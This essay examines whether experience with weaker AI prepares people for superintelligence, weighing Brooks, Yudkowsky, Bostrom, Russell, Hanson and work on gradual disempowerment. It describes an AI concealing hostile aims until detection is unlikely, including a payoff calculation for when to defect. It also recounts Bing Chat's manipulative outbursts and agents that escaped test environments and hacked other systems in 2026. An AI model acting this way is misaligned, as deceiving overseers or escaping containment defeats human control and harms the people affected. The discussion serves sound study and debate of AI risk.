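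The investment boom fits Christiano's forecast better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano predicted a huge expansion of chip manufacturing and AI spending, financed largely in the hope of future profit. Yudkowsky said this was nearly impossible under his own model. But Christiano had in mind trillions of dollars in annual research spending and probably trillions in revenue, so the boom would have to grow much larger to match his forecast.

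AI's effects are uneven. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimated that AI would eventually improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs worldwide, and said some of this was already visible. The change is clearest in programming. Even advertising has changed quickly. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, but a year later almost every AI advertisement was for them.

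The streets those buses use have changed less. Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, which Brooks points out is tiny compared with the number of cars there. Robots vacuum floors, but nobody has demonstrated even a laboratory prototype that can find its way around almost any cluttered American house. The household in *Bicentennial Man* has a robot servant but no tablet, whereas real households got tablets first and now have software that can write programs, but still have no robot servant. If superintelligence arrived within the next few years, much of the work done at desks would already be changing, but most roads, homes and factories would be much as they were in 2017.

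## Would experience with weaker machines prepare us?

Brooks's third premise is that living with weaker machines will teach people to handle stronger ones. Even if the remaining steps to superintelligence come quickly, people have already had several years with chatbots and coding assistants. But Brooks does not say why they would notice the right problems or agree to act on them.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a more careful version of the premise from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. In 2019 Shah expected AI failures short of extinction to come before any that caused extinction. People would presumably learn from the smaller failures, "and not just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". He gave the example of fairness, which became a large field of research after somebody noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. Ambartsoumean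 and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how a future system will fail or how fast takeoff will be. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't show that people would learn nothing from small failures.

Much depends on whether people can recover when AI fails. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to compare arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. It finds that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, agree about the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. The two disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each advance, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative machines the way spam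 filters block junk mail, while Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance.

### Smoke under the door

In October 2017, a month after Brooks's blog post, Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for AGI. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. People leave when the alarm sounds because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021) restates the argument as the claim that no advance in AI will be clear enough to make it socially acceptable to worry openly.

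Yudkowsky relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked people to fill in a questionnaire, either alone or in groups of three, and then released white smoke through a vent. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, gives the results. People working alone noticed the smoke after about 5 seconds, and 75% reported it within four minutes. In the groups, the first person to notice took more than 20 seconds, and only 12% of groups reported the smoke within four minutes. In five of the eight groups nobody ever reported it, even when it filled the room.

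If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignored one another, at least one would report it in about 98% of groups, since 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98. Evidently, each person instead looked at the others, saw them sitting calmly, and concluded that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky notes that in another version, two actors pretended not to care about the smoke, and only 10% of the real participants reported it.

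Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to interpretation. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess required less general intelligence than some had supposed. Experts can miss the signs too. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, after most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers.

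The experiment is a limited guide to real emergencies. The textbook reports a 2011 analysis of more than 105 studies, which confirmed that people help more when fewer others are present, but found a smaller difference when the need for help was obvious. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* adds that in violent or dangerous emergencies, the presence of others can make people more likely to step in. In security camera footage from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public aggression. So people do act when a danger is obvious, but this supports Brooks's view only if the danger from AI becomes obvious while people can still act on it.

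A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people also obey fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. Brooks could say that weaker machines will provide the drills. Grace replies more directly that people took great care over nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and recombinant DNA, though there was no single moment when worrying became respectable. She also lists Covid, but Yudkowsky considers it a failure. In the debate with Christiano, he complained that the world was in some sense alarmed, yet regulators kept to their leisurely pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had their own doses. Both views can be right, because people can take a danger seriously and still respond too slowly.

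Accidents can change behaviour. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), gives the example of nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Italy abandoned it in 1990, and between 1991 and 2010 the world added new capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. Accidents may do less to deter countries from building AGI, because a country that gives up reactors can get its electricity elsewhere, but it may expect a rival to build AGI if it stops.

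*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to examine such a race. It predicts that a "warning shot", a disaster too small to threaten humanity's survival, would not by itself slow the race. To see why, suppose a country would lose D in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The country puts the chance of catastrophe at p if it deploys AGI first and q if its rival does. Deploying first changes its expected loss by (p − q)D. If p equals q, this is zero however large D is. If the country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's, p is smaller than q, and a warning shot that raises its estimate of D gives it more reason to hurry.

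In this model, a warning shot helps only if people turn its lesson into rules that bind competitors and change what they stand to gain or lose. Such rules could include legal liability for the harm competitors cause or an obligation to share enormous profits.

### Machines that behave while they are weak

People can learn from accidents only if the machines visibly go wrong. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. Its developers test it in a closed environment, and the smarter it gets, the better it behaves. They conclude that smarter means safer and let it out, and the rule that had worked well until then suddenly fails.

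Yudkowsky explains why weaker machines might not misbehave in milder ways first. Before a machine that can hide everything it is doing, there will be one that can hide 95% of it, though perhaps only two hours earlier. That earlier machine will not try anything, because it would get caught. Suppose a machine gains G if it acts against its operators undetected, loses L if they catch it, and has a probability p of escaping detection. Acting is worthwhile only when pG > (1 − p)L. If L is nineteen times G, p must be above 95%, so a machine with a 50% chance and one with a 94% chance would both behave perfectly. Yudkowsky expects the operators to be delighted with a system that has learned to avoid whatever they object to.

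If he is right, Brooks's sequence of unpleasant machines could lose the stages just before the end, which are the most useful. But the argument holds only if a machine understands its situation and plans patiently before it makes any revealing mistakes. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that a "sordid stumble" is more likely, in which a machine with bad aims gives itself away before it has learned to hide them. People often catch children lying because children start to lie before they are good at it. How much these early mistakes would help depends on how long the clumsy stage lasts, and on whether developers correct the machine's aims or only train it not to get caught.

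The philosopher John Danaher objected to Bostrom's reasoning by comparing it to that of sceptical theists. They answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so suffering that looks pointless is no evidence against God. Similarly, if a dangerous machine would behave exactly like a safe one, years of good behaviour are no evidence of safety. No amount of ordinary experience could then count against Bostrom's view, which is awkward but doesn't make it false. Developers would need other evidence of safety, for instance from examining how a machine reaches its decisions, whereas Brooks's premise is about learning from experience.

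### Understanding without caring

A treacherous machine must understand what people object to without sharing their objections. Brooks had ruled this out, arguing that a machine clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm. Russell quoted that passage in 2019. His reply is the best-known direct answer to Brooks's essay, but it does not address Hollywood scenarios.

Russell accepts that the machine may well understand the harm it causes, but it can still have no reason to avoid that harm. If the best way to achieve its goals causes problems for people, those goals must have left out something people value. Russell compares the machine to a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

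Russell's reply answers Brooks's claim that such a machine is impossible. But Russell goes too far when he calls the behaviour "inevitable", since it follows only if a machine pursues a fixed goal and the goal is incomplete, and he himself proposes building machines that do not work this way. His reply leaves open whether people would notice incomplete goals in weaker machines and correct them. He gives one discouraging example, the social media algorithms that learned to get more clicks by manipulating what people want. These were weak machines with a badly chosen goal, and companies had deployed them worldwide before most people saw the problem.

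### One robot or many

The economist Robin Hanson found something much like a Hollywood scenario in Russell's own work. *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson's 2020 review of the book from which Russell adapted the article, discusses Robbie, a robot loyal only to its owner, Harriet. Russell worries that Robbie will steal from online bank accounts for her, delay other people's planes, and push into checkout queues. He also worries that even if the law prevented outright crimes, Robbie would find legal ways to benefit Harriet that became intolerable on a large scale.

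Hanson replies that Russell "seems to imagine a situation where only Harriet has an advanced robot". He argues that if nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it, so smart robot servants would cause no more trouble of this kind than smart human servants do. Russell has put one new machine into a society that otherwise has only people to defend it. Brooks makes the same complaint in his essay but doesn't apply it to a particular text.

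The criticism works well for household robots of similar ability, but less well for the first superintelligence, which might have no equals to police it. It also depends on the other robots staying loyal to their owners. If they all had the same flaw, or found that they could gain more by cooperating with one another, each additional robot might misbehave as well as police the others.

Hanson also thinks it is too early to redesign AI around a danger nobody can describe in detail. Engineers have almost always waited until they had fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he compares Russell's warning to a warning in 1500 about nuclear weapons. Russell instead compares the danger to an asteroid due in 2069, which nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare for. Hanson's approach works only if the designs become clear early enough to fix, so it depends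 on the same slow takeoff as Brooks's.

### Losing control without a rebellion

A slow takeoff could also go badly even if every machine did exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does this work more cheaply, companies and states will have less reason to care what people want.

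They compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies could become similarly unresponsive. Businesses that insist on close human supervision would lose customers to those that don't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. The economy might grow rapidly throughout, so anyone judging by the usual statistics would think all was well.

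This possibility is particularly awkward for Brooks because sensible adjustments could make matters worse. If people lose their jobs and the government supports them with money from AI companies, that solves an immediate problem but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice the trend and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

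The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that they underestimate how hard people would fight, and that their scenario contains many processes that reinforce the decline and none that oppose it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the loom-breakers were. Jedlička also expects the effects to differ between countries, with the European Union perhaps coping better than the United States.

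Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which fear or hope about advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development before the technology arrives. He expects this adaptation to involve strikes, political conflict and possibly violence, whereas Brooks pictured engineers adding controls to a disagreeable robot.

Conflict makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it does not guarantee a better outcome. Jedlička acknowledges that the loom-breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer to him. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and uprisings are harder to put down when soldiers can refuse orders. AI could weaken both forms of resistance, so resistance would have the best chance of success while people's work was still needed.

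### The unpleasant machines so far

Microsoft's Bing Chat was the first famous machine to fit Brooks's description. In February 2023, users of the new chatbot found that it sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional, defensive, manipulative or hostile. Kulveit and colleagues recount that the conversations spread widely online and did little harm. AI companies now usually modify the models they offer to customers so that nothing like Sydney appears.

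Brooks could fairly claim this as a success, since an unpleasant machine appeared and people changed it. But the change was shallower than it looks. Sydney's conversations, and news stories about them, became part of the text on which developers train later models. A few lines of prompting could easily produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Companies had learned to keep Sydney's behaviour out of their products without removing the underlying pattern, which is close to the hacking around problems that Shah hoped people would avoid.

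In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed more serious incidents, in which AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. A user who had learned from Sydney to distrust a hostile chatbot would have been no better prepared for these agents, which could cause trouble without being rude. Other developers and governments could learn from the disclosures, but the escapes also showed that two of the leading companies could not reliably contain their own machines.

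OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Any changes OpenAI made in August had not prevented the model from gaining that access.

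OpenAI described further changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This is real adaptation, much like Brooks's 2002 prediction that engineers would put controls in their robots. Using machines to test the containment of other machines also somewhat resembles Hanson's idea of robots that police one another. But a halt order helps only after somebody notices a problem, and a machine biding its time would give nobody a reason to send one.

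Governments have also begun to respond. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU had passed the law two years earlier, before the escapes. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, which would be a response to the escapes.

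A warning shot alone would not change the incentives in a race, but fines and market restrictions could. A company that expects AGI to be worth many times its present turnover might still accept a 3% fine, so the power to keep a model off the European market may matter more. The law also may not cover what happened. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a dangerous model once it was on sale, but not while its developers were still testing whether they could contain it.
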